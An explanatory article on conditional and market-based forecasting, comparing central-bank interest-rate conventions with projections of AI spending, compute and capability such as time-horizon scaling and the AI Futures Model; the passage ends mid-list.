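# Conditional and Market-Based Forecasts of AI Capability and Compute

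## What is the difference between a conditional forecast and a market-based one?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a milestone such as doing the whole job of a software engineer. Most quantitative forecasts start from computing power, because developers have improved their systems largely by using more of it. Computing power costs money, so a forecast about AI in 2030 usually implies something about how much companies will spend on data centres and chips before then. Some forecasters assume a course for that spending and work out what follows. Others use evidence of what people already expect, such as company plans, financial analysts' estimates, share and bond prices, prediction platforms or expert panels.

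"Conditional" describes what the forecaster claims and "market-based" describes where the numbers came from, so a forecast can be both, and many are.

### What each kind of forecast claims

A *conditional projection* states what would follow if a stated assumption held, with no claim that it will hold. An invented example is that if spending on AI chips doubles every year until 2028, the largest AI model of that year will take ten times the computing power of today's largest. The *conditioning path* is the assumed course of the input over time, here the yearly doubling. If spending collapsed in 2027, that would not show the projection to be wrong, so such projections are hard to score.

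An *unconditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen, with every possible path weighted by its probability. In practice, forecasters only approximate this because nobody lists every path. A *scenario* is an internally consistent set of assumptions and their consequences, with or without a probability attached. A *market-based forecast* takes its path or probabilities from the expectations of others. "Market" here includes company plans and expert panels as well as things that have a price.

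A forecaster might estimate computing power by adding up the *consensus estimate* of next year's spending at each large technology company, meaning the average of the financial analysts' published forecasts, and running a model on the total. The result is still a conditional forecast, even though the forecaster made no spending assumption of their own, because it assumes that the companies will spend what the analysts expect. The analysts may be wrong, and the result doesn't show how much computing power there would be in that case. A reader therefore needs to know where the spending estimate came from and, separately, whether the forecaster gave probabilities to any other spending levels. Using a market-based estimate answers only the first question.

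### How central banks chose their paths

Central banks faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. A central bank forecasts inflation, which depends on interest rates. But the bank also sets the official rate, so it has to assume something about its own future decisions. It can assume the rate will stay at today's level throughout the forecast, or it can use the path that investors expect, which economists can work out from the yields on government bonds of different maturities.

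In 1997, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set Britain's interest rate, began publishing a projection that assumed the rate would stay constant. In 1998, it added one that assumed the rate would follow the path implied by market prices. In the August 2004 *Inflation Report*, the committee made the market-based projection the main one and kept the constant-rate projection as a supplement.

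Its main reason concerned expectations. A change in the official rate affects spending and asset prices more if people think it will last. When the economy is weak and inflation is below target, the rate will be low and people will expect it to rise later. A projection that keeps the rate low then implies that the committee surprises the public every quarter, and the modellers have to make asset prices jump each time. If the projection follows the market path instead, the rate moves roughly as people expected, so the modellers don't have to add these jumps.

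The committee also wanted to look three years ahead instead of two, and assuming a constant rate distorts a forecast more over a longer period. To show this, the Bank of England mechanically extended its February 2004 projection into a third year. With the rate fixed at 4%, inflation rose sharply in that year. With the market path, rising rates eliminated the excess demand and inflation settled near the 2% target. The Bank said it chose February because investors then expected an unusually steep rise in rates. In August the two assumptions were close, with a constant rate of 4.75% and a market path that rose from 4.9% at the end of 2004 to 5.2% in 2007.

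The projection was still a conditional forecast. The committee called the market path a benchmark assumption and saw a "high probability that official interest rates will not follow this path". Investors might judge the economy differently from the committee, and events would probably surprise both. Market prices can also misstate investors' expectations because they can contain a *risk premium*, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. The Bank checked for one by comparing the market path with a Reuters poll of economists, who on average expected rates of 5.0% at the end of 2004 and 5.15% a year later. The market path was close to these figures, at 4.9% and 5.0% for the same quarters, so the Bank concluded that any premium was small.

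The Bank also used the prices of options, which are contracts that pay out if rates move beyond a set level, to chart how likely investors thought various future rates were. The calculation assumed that investors were indifferent to risk, which would not hold if prices included a risk premium. The chart showed a wide spread of possible rates, but the Bank based its growth and inflation projections on the one central path.

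The European Central Bank (ECB) made the same change two years later with much less explanation. Its March 2006 projections held the three-month interest rate at 2.55% throughout but let long-term rates and oil prices follow market expectations (ECB, 2006). This was an odd mixture, because long-term rates already reflect where investors think short-term rates are going. The June *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2006) used market expectations for the short-term rate as well, which rose from an average of 3.1% in 2006 to 3.9% in 2007. The ECB described the change as purely technical and said it was meant to improve the quality and internal consistency of the projections.

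It also reported that the new method had very little effect on projected growth and inflation, so a better-sourced path may not change a forecast much. A single projection can also combine several kinds of path. The staff took some paths from markets, but they held the exchange rate at its recent level of 1.27 dollars to the euro and took government spending from national budget plans.

### When the forecaster disagrees with the path

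A drawback of using a market path is that the forecaster may not believe it. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review of the Bank's methods, Ben Bernanke (2024) stressed that its headline forecast is not necessarily the committee's best guess of what will happen. By convention, the Bank takes interest rates from the market curve, energy prices from futures, and taxes and public spending from official announcements.

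In February 2021, the public-spending convention led the Bank to forecast higher unemployment than actually occurred. The government was then paying part of the wages of workers whom firms had sent home in the pandemic, and most people expected it to renew the scheme. Because the government had not yet announced the renewal, the convention required the Bank to leave it out of the forecast. The announcement came shortly afterwards. Bernanke also attributes part of a larger error to conditioning assumptions. In November 2022, the Bank forecast a long but mild recession that never came.

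Bernanke recommended that the committee give the market-path forecast less prominence, warn readers clearly when it disagrees with an assumption, and publish alternative scenarios. The Bank of England accepted all twelve of his recommendations, as MNI reported in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. Several other central banks avoid the difficulty by publishing a forecast of their own policy rate. In Aikman and Barwell's (2026) survey of reactions to the review, the Bank's regular observers asked, among other questions, whether it should do the same.

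The committee used the new approach in April 2026, when a war in Iran was unsettling energy prices. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of a single forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that in the mildest scenario, oil and gas prices followed the futures curves. By July the committee had returned to a central projection, alongside two scenarios. All three used the market's interest-rate path, and the Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) warned that together they did not reflect the full distribution of outcomes.

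In November the committee raised the rate to 4%. According to Hannon (2026), in *Bank of England hebt Zinsen erstmals seit Beginn des Iran-Kriegs an*, investors had been expecting 5% by the end of 2027, while the policymakers signalled that one more step, to 4.25%, was likely. Any projection based on the investors' path at that time would have assumed higher rates than the committee expected.

### Putting probabilities on the paths

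What turns a set of conditional projections into an unconditional forecast is the law of total probability. Take a milestone in AI, and suppose that spending can go only two ways. If it stays fast, the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date. If it slows, the chance is 20%. The forecaster thinks fast spending 70% likely and slow spending 30% likely. Then:

P(milestone) = P(milestone if fast) × P(fast) + P(milestone if slow) × P(slow)

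= 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48

The unconditional chance is 48%. The rule works only if the paths exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. A forecaster who writes three scenarios and gives them weights that add up to 100% implicitly assumes that no other future is possible.

A reader who sees only the most likely path would take 60% as the forecast, which is twelve points too high. The Bank of England's main projections are similar in that they are *modal*, meaning they show the single most likely outcome. When the risks lie mostly on one side, the probability-weighted average differs from the mode, and the Bank publishes both.

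Moving ten points of probability from fast to slow spending lowers the overall forecast by four points, so someone who thinks the two equally likely gets 40%. This is a good reason to publish the conditional forecasts alongside the total. A reader who accepts the forecaster's view of the technology but distrusts their view of the economy can then recalculate the total with different weights, which they couldn't do from the 48% alone.

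Averaging the paths first and running the model once does not give the same result. Suppose fast spending means $1,000 billion a year and slow spending means $400 billion. With the same weights, the average is $820 billion. Suppose also that the milestone has a 60% chance at any level above $800 billion and a 20% chance below it. The model gives 60% when run on the average path, but the unconditional probability is still 48%. A consensus estimate is also an average, so even an honest one need not produce an unconditional forecast when it is fed into a model as a single path.

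### From spending to capability

In AI forecasting, spending takes the place of the interest rate. Forecasters usually estimate chip supply from spending, computing power from chip supply, and what AI systems can do from computing power.

The spending is mostly *capital expenditure* (capex), money that companies put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Companies use it to buy *compute*, or computing power for AI, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), chips or electrical power. *Training compute* is the compute used to build one model, as opposed to running it for users. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, if a new method gets the same result with a third of the arithmetic, a training run of unchanged size counts as three times as large.

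Forecasts of AI capability often use two measures. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single score.

A forecast that goes from investment to compute to capability adds a condition at each step. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates from past trends. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when the study was written, and the chip clusters to train them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI states that compute can stay on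 trend as long as investment keeps growing. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the things that could break the trend. Its capability forecasts cover only tasks on which AI already shows progress, and it does not think it can predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Capability also affects investment, since the prospect of more useful systems is a reason to keep investing.

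A forecast can also start in the middle of the chain. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) starts with how many chips factories can make. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and their production, limited by advanced packaging and the fast memory that AI chips need, to grow 1.65-fold. Together, these would multiply the world's stock of AI compute by about 2.25 each year, taking it from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He forecast total spending on AI data centres of $1 trillion in 2027.

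Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and he marks which parts depend on it. His estimates of how many chips will exist and who will own them are largely independent of the scenario, but his estimates of what the leading company will do with them, such as running a million copies of a superintelligent system, depend on it far more. A reader who finds *AI 2027* far-fetched can therefore accept most of the chip estimates without accepting the estimates of how the chips will be used. The chip estimates still depend partly on AI progress. Dean expects the average chip in 2027 to perform at 2.4 times the level of an H100, where the older trend would give 2.2, and the difference comes mainly from specialised chips that he expects AI to help design.

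## How is an assumed spending path turned into an amount of compute?

Once a forecaster has assumed how much companies will spend, the rest is multiplication and division. Dividing the money by the cost of an installed chip gives a number of chips, and multiplying by the speed of each chip gives their combined computing power. One laboratory, meaning a company or division that builds leading AI models, controls some of that power and devotes part of its share to a single training run. Written as one product, the compute for that run is:

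training compute = (S ÷ c) × f × a × b × u × T

Here S is a year's spending, c is the cost of one installed chip, and f is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. The laboratory's share of the chips is a, and the share of those it uses for the run is b. The *utilisation*, u, is the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. T is the length of the run in seconds.

The formula counts only the chips bought with one year's spending. Laboratories also keep using older chips, so forecasters usually add up several years of purchases before taking a laboratory's share. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, sales have grown so fast that the last two years' chips would make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wore out.

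### What $100 billion buys

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, give a usable set of unit costs. They take Nvidia's Rubin generation of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) as the standard chip. Each costs $80,500, including its part of the server, and draws 3 kW. Cooling and electrical losses multiply the power draw by 1.2, which makes 3.6 kW. A data centre costs $15 million per megawatt (MW) and new power supply costs $2,500 per kW. For one GPU, that gives:

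- chip and server: $80,500
- data centre: 3.6 kW × $15,000 = $54,000
- power supply: 3.6 kW × $2,500 = $9,000

The total cost is $143,500 per GPU, so $100 billion buys about 700,000 GPUs, which together draw about 2.5 GW. Only 56% of the money goes to chips and servers.

This calculation applies the building and power costs to the full 3.6 kW. Lee and Greenbaum don't state which load they mean, and the industry often measures a data centre by the power of its computing equipment alone. If both costs apply only to the 3 kW that the chip draws, the total per GPU falls to $133,000, and the same budget buys about 750,000 GPUs. Lee and Greenbaum also assume that companies will reuse existing sites, so they leave out 15% of the data-centre space needed in 2026, which would have a similar effect.

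Analysts disagree by more than this about the total cost. The worked example comes to $40 billion per gigawatt. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for an earlier generation of chips, and Nvidia estimated $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Some of the spread comes from measuring different loads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, for the same buildings. A forecaster who combines a cost per gigawatt measured one way with a capacity measured the other way will be wrong by almost half.

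### From chips to a training run

Lee and Greenbaum give no speed for the chip. In his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean projected 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a Rubin GPU, six times the speed of an H100, so 700,000 of them equal 4.2 million H100s. If one laboratory has 10% of these chips, puts 40% of its share into a training run, achieves 30% utilisation and trains for 100 days, the run uses about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For comparison, Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training.

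The early factors in the formula rest on better evidence than the later ones. Companies report their capex, but they don't usually separate the AI part. Dean estimated that AI servers took 55% of Microsoft's capex in 2024 but only 33% of Amazon's, and he had to guess how these shares would change. Cost per chip also varies by buyer. He calculated that Google, which designs its own chips, paid about $22,000 for the computing power of one H100, compared with $39,000 for Microsoft.

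The speed that manufacturers publish for a chip depends on how precisely it does arithmetic. An H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Forecasters avoid some of the confusion by counting in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips sold have 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of two. They are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments.

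Forecasters mostly guess what share of a laboratory's compute goes into its main training run. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments, not final training runs. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development, and the rest went to serving users. If most of the research compute still went to experiments, final training runs got less than a quarter of the total.

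Utilisation and run length are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20–60% for utilisation, based on past models, and starts from runs of 100 days. Its later study *AI in 2030* cites reports that runs have settled at around two months. If the training share in the example above is 20–40%, utilisation is 20–60%, and the run lasts 60–100 days, the same $100 billion gives between 9 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This tenfold range does not include uncertainty about the spending itself.

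### How four projections fill in the steps

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumed that developers would be willing to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI has since estimated that the cost of training leading models grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than Cotra assumed, so her growth rate is now mainly of historical interest. More recent projections start from purchases that companies have made or from the output of chip factories.

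**The *AI 2027* compute forecast.** Because Dean starts from chip production, he goes through the first steps in reverse and multiplies by a falling cost per chip to get the spending. These are his figures from April 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Hardware cost per H100-equivalent | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
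| Spending on AI data centres | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power needed | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

For a training run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumes that the world has 18 million H100-equivalents, that the leading laboratory has 9% of them, and that it uses 40% of its share for the run. That makes about 650,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation over eight months, they perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches his published figure.

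Dean's estimate of the stock at the end of 2025 is close to Epoch AI's. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then and that about 16 million were operating. But the stock tripled that year, while Dean's figures imply that it roughly doubled. His estimate seems to have ended up close because he started from a higher figure for 2024. Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which is ahead of his path.

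Dean's power forecast was less accurate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice his figure for 2025. He assumed 0.75 kW per H100-equivalent in 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of that year, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kW each. A forecaster who used Dean's ratio to convert available power into chips would have overestimated the number of chips.

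Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also works backwards, from compute to the spending it would require. It extends the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute to 2030, when the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. That run would need about $200 billion worth of chips and roughly 10 GW of power. Epoch AI expects most of the growth to come from using more chips at once. It doubts that runs will get much longer, because a model that takes too long to train risks being overtaken by one that starts later on better chips with better methods.

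A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 39 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30% utilisation, or nearly twice the number sold by the end of 2025. If the stock of H100-equivalents kept growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate in *AI in 2030*, it would rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 560 million four years later, and the run would need about 7% of it. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5% of the stock when it wrote the study.

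Compute has so far grown at least as fast as the projection requires. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. These figures are only indirect evidence about training runs, because Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025.

**Epoch AI's model-count projection.** Of the four, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* comes closest to assuming a spending path in the ordinary sense. It projects how many notable models will exceed given levels of training compute, which matters for laws that use such thresholds. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest training run: investment in the hardware, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. The other three are the total number of notable models a year, the number trained with compute within a factor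 of ten of the largest run, and the historical spread of compute across models.

Epoch AI ran this model for three scenarios. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by then. In the aggressive one, investors believe that widespread automation is close, and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion. The projected number of AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 is 61 in the conservative scenario, 235 in the median and 528 in the aggressive.

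Epoch AI also considered power needs when it set these spending paths. It added up the power needed to train all the models in its early drafts and decided that the totals for 2030 were too high, so it cut the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Even after the cut, training alone would need about 700 GW in the aggressive scenario, while most forecasts for all AI use in 2030 centred on 100 GW. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

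The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depended less on investment than on how compute is spread across models. By 2030 the largest runs easily pass that level in every scenario, so extra money makes them bigger without adding many models to the count. Investment matters much more at 10²⁸ FLOP, where the first model appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative.

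The conservative path already looks low. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to start operating in 2026. At Epoch AI's typical costs, a one-gigawatt site holds about $20 billion of computing hardware, so a 1.5 GW site would hold about $30 billion, the level at which investment stops growing on this path. However, companies may not use a whole site for one training run, and planned data centres may open late.

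**The Europe 2031 compute forecast.** The compute forecast in Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, doesn't use spending at all. It has capacity grow from 30 GW in early 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold at the end because the supply of chipmaking equipment can't keep up. The path follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. An earlier draft of the forecast gave the group's new projection as 300 GW by 2030, down from the 435 GW it had projected in 2025.

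At $30–40 billion per gigawatt, adding 340 GW would cost $10–14 trillion. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, derived from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales, companies spend $7.6 trillion on AI chips, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031. So either building gets much cheaper or Europe 2031 implicitly assumes that companies will spend much more than those forecasts imply.

Measuring compute in gigawatts also affects the regional results. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back. Using gigawatts distorts the comparison between Europe and America less, because their data centres use the same chips.

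### When money can't buy more chips

The formula uses the same cost per chip however much companies spend. But if factories are already producing all they can, more spending raises prices before it raises output. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, when compute was scarce. A projection that doubles spending and keeps the old unit costs will therefore overstate the number of chips, at least until suppliers expand.

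Dean's figure of 1.65-fold yearly growth in chip production to 2027 reflects limits on *advanced packaging*, the process that joins processors to memory, and *high-bandwidth memory*, the stacked chips that supply processors with data. Suppliers more than doubled their capacity for both in 2024. He thought they could keep doubling it each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make and would use up part of the gain. Memory has since become a serious constraint. According to SemiWiki (2026), a discussion site for the chip industry, high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so producing more of it leaves less silicon for other products. Digitimes reports a projection that the whole memory market will grow from $151 billion in 2025 to $464 billion in 2026. Some of that increase comes from higher prices, so the amount of memory would grow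 by less.

After 2027, Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. Drawing on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 there will be about 700 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits onto wafers. If these machines made only AI chips, they could produce enough from 2026 onwards for 780–870 GW of data centres. Half of their capacity would be enough for 390–430 GW, a little more than the forecast needs. Half is a large share to assume, given Dean's estimate that in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced processes at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

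A 10 GW training run would use more electricity than almost any single power station produces, so Epoch AI expects developers to spread the largest runs over several sites. Companies can also add off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries. The International Energy Agency judges in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks across the supply chain have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but it sees room for faster growth after 2030 if investment removes those bottlenecks.

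Construction takes time too. xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of the five schedules that Quartz reported. Chips also have to be installed after they are delivered. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Lee and Greenbaum think that delays mostly postpone the build-out without shrinking it. But they say that if enough projects stall at once, investors may start to doubt that the revenue will arrive in time, and companies may then cut their plans. A physical limit would then change the spending path itself, which none of these projections models.

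### How far one laboratory can outgrow the world

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world total only if its share rises. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for xAI. The figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses. Together the five had about 6 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide.

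If the laboratory and the world each grow at a steady rate, then after t years:

share = starting share × (laboratory's growth ÷ world's growth)ᵗ

In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in under five. It would reach 100% within another year, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the world total.

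They would probably slow down before that. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Google plans to give about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Other customers have long contracts. A laboratory can outbid them, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second, but outbidding gets more expensive as less compute remains available.

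Dean forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027. In his forecast, the world's stock of compute grows about tenfold, and the company's share of it rises about fourfold, from 5% to 20%. The share could rise fourfold only once more, to 80%, so extending the 40-fold growth beyond 2027 without checking the share would soon give one company more chips than exist.

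Once the leading laboratories have most of the compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry's compute quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that annual spending would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027, which it thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, compute would still increase for some years, because companies would add new and faster chips to the ones they already had.

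## How is an amount of compute turned into a forecast of capability?

Forecasters usually turn a projection of the size of future training runs into a forecast of capability in two steps. They first adjust the projected compute for improvements in algorithms, which gives effective compute. They then fit a curve that links effective compute to a measure of capability, such as the time horizon or the ECI.

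METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon as a measure. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times as much compute the earlier model would have needed to match the later one, using the older algorithms and about three months of adaptation.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates growth in effective compute from three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. It also cites an estimate of sixfold for algorithms, which would double the product.

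The growth of capability depends on both how fast effective compute grows and how capability scales with it. If effective compute grows exponentially, capability grows linearly when each equal step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, and exponentially when capability is proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or anything in between.

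### Why time horizons might grow in step with compute

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the first trend if the second slowed down. They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

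Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is a multiplier for better algorithms, and F is any smooth function. Suppose that 1% more training compute, with unchanged algorithms, lengthens the horizon by γ%. Because F depends only on the product of A and C, 1% better algorithms must have the same effect. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity (strictly, of its logarithm) gives:

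g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

They then need a rule for how fast algorithms improve, and they take one from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too slowly, this ratio rises and algorithms speed up. If A grows too fast, the ratio falls and they slow down. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast:

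g(A) = (λ ÷ β) × g(E)

At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only months. Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as a developer's total research compute, R. Substituting this into the equation for the horizon gives their main result:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g(R)

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If λ and β are fixed, γ must have been constant too, which is true only if F is a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic). If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

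Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454, so doubling the training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by 37%. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. Together, these values give a multiplier on research compute of about 0.89, so doubling all research compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 85%. The same equations imply that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times.

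For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its successors need a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 14 months. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes eight months and the wait is 27 months.

Now suppose that the same model's 80% horizon is 4 hours. Reaching 167 hours at that reliability takes 5.4 doublings, so the slowdown lengthens the wait from 22 months to 43. It doubles the wait in both cases, so it adds more time when the model has further to go.

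### What the evidence for the rule is worth

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked for models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They chose two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from other benchmarks.

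Whitfill and colleagues fitted one common slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (an R² of 0.906). Some of the remaining error arose because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

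This is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on only two families, and the trend flattened somewhat at the top of that range. A curve that allows for flattening fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, a compute slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two years on the straight line.

The line could also bend upward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If so, Whitfill and colleagues' estimated delays would be too long.

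The assumption of constant growth looks weaker now than when it was made. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated measurements, puts the doubling time of time horizons for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, half the earlier figure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Unless compute growth also sped up, each unit of compute growth now brings more horizon growth than before. Slower compute growth might still reduce horizon growth in proportion, but from a faster starting rate.

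### The projection from OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI. They used the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and its own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that total compute would grow after 2030 as it did in the last year of the forecast.

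On this path, compute stays close to its old growth rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. Models that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the trend. Whitfill and colleagues call the exercise mainly illustrative and published a web tool that lets readers enter other compute paths.

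OpenAI has since made larger spending plans, so the input is out of date. A bigger total changes the forecast less than its size suggests, unless it also postpones the slowdown in compute growth. If OpenAI has twice as much compute in every year from 2028, but its compute then grows no faster than in the old plan, the horizon is 85% longer in each later year. Milestones then arrive about a year earlier, assuming the horizon is doubling every 14 months by that time. If the extra spending instead keeps compute growing at the old fast rate for two more years before growth halves, later milestones arrive two years earlier.

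### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project also makes capability depend on effective compute, but in its model better AI speeds up the research that produces better algorithms. The model simulates this loop in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an *Automated Coder*, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself without them.

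Extra coding labour helps less and less as compute for experiments becomes scarce, so the speed of the later stages depends heavily on research taste. The AI Futures Project warns that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model translates effective compute into ECI points on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In the August 2026 version, the index starts at 161 and initially rises by 15 points a year. The forecaster then has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and by August the project had three ways to do so:

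- **Time horizon.** The forecaster extends the horizon trend to the length at which AI could take over all coding. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough.
- **Coding uplift.** Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecaster extends its growth to the level that an Automated Coder would provide.
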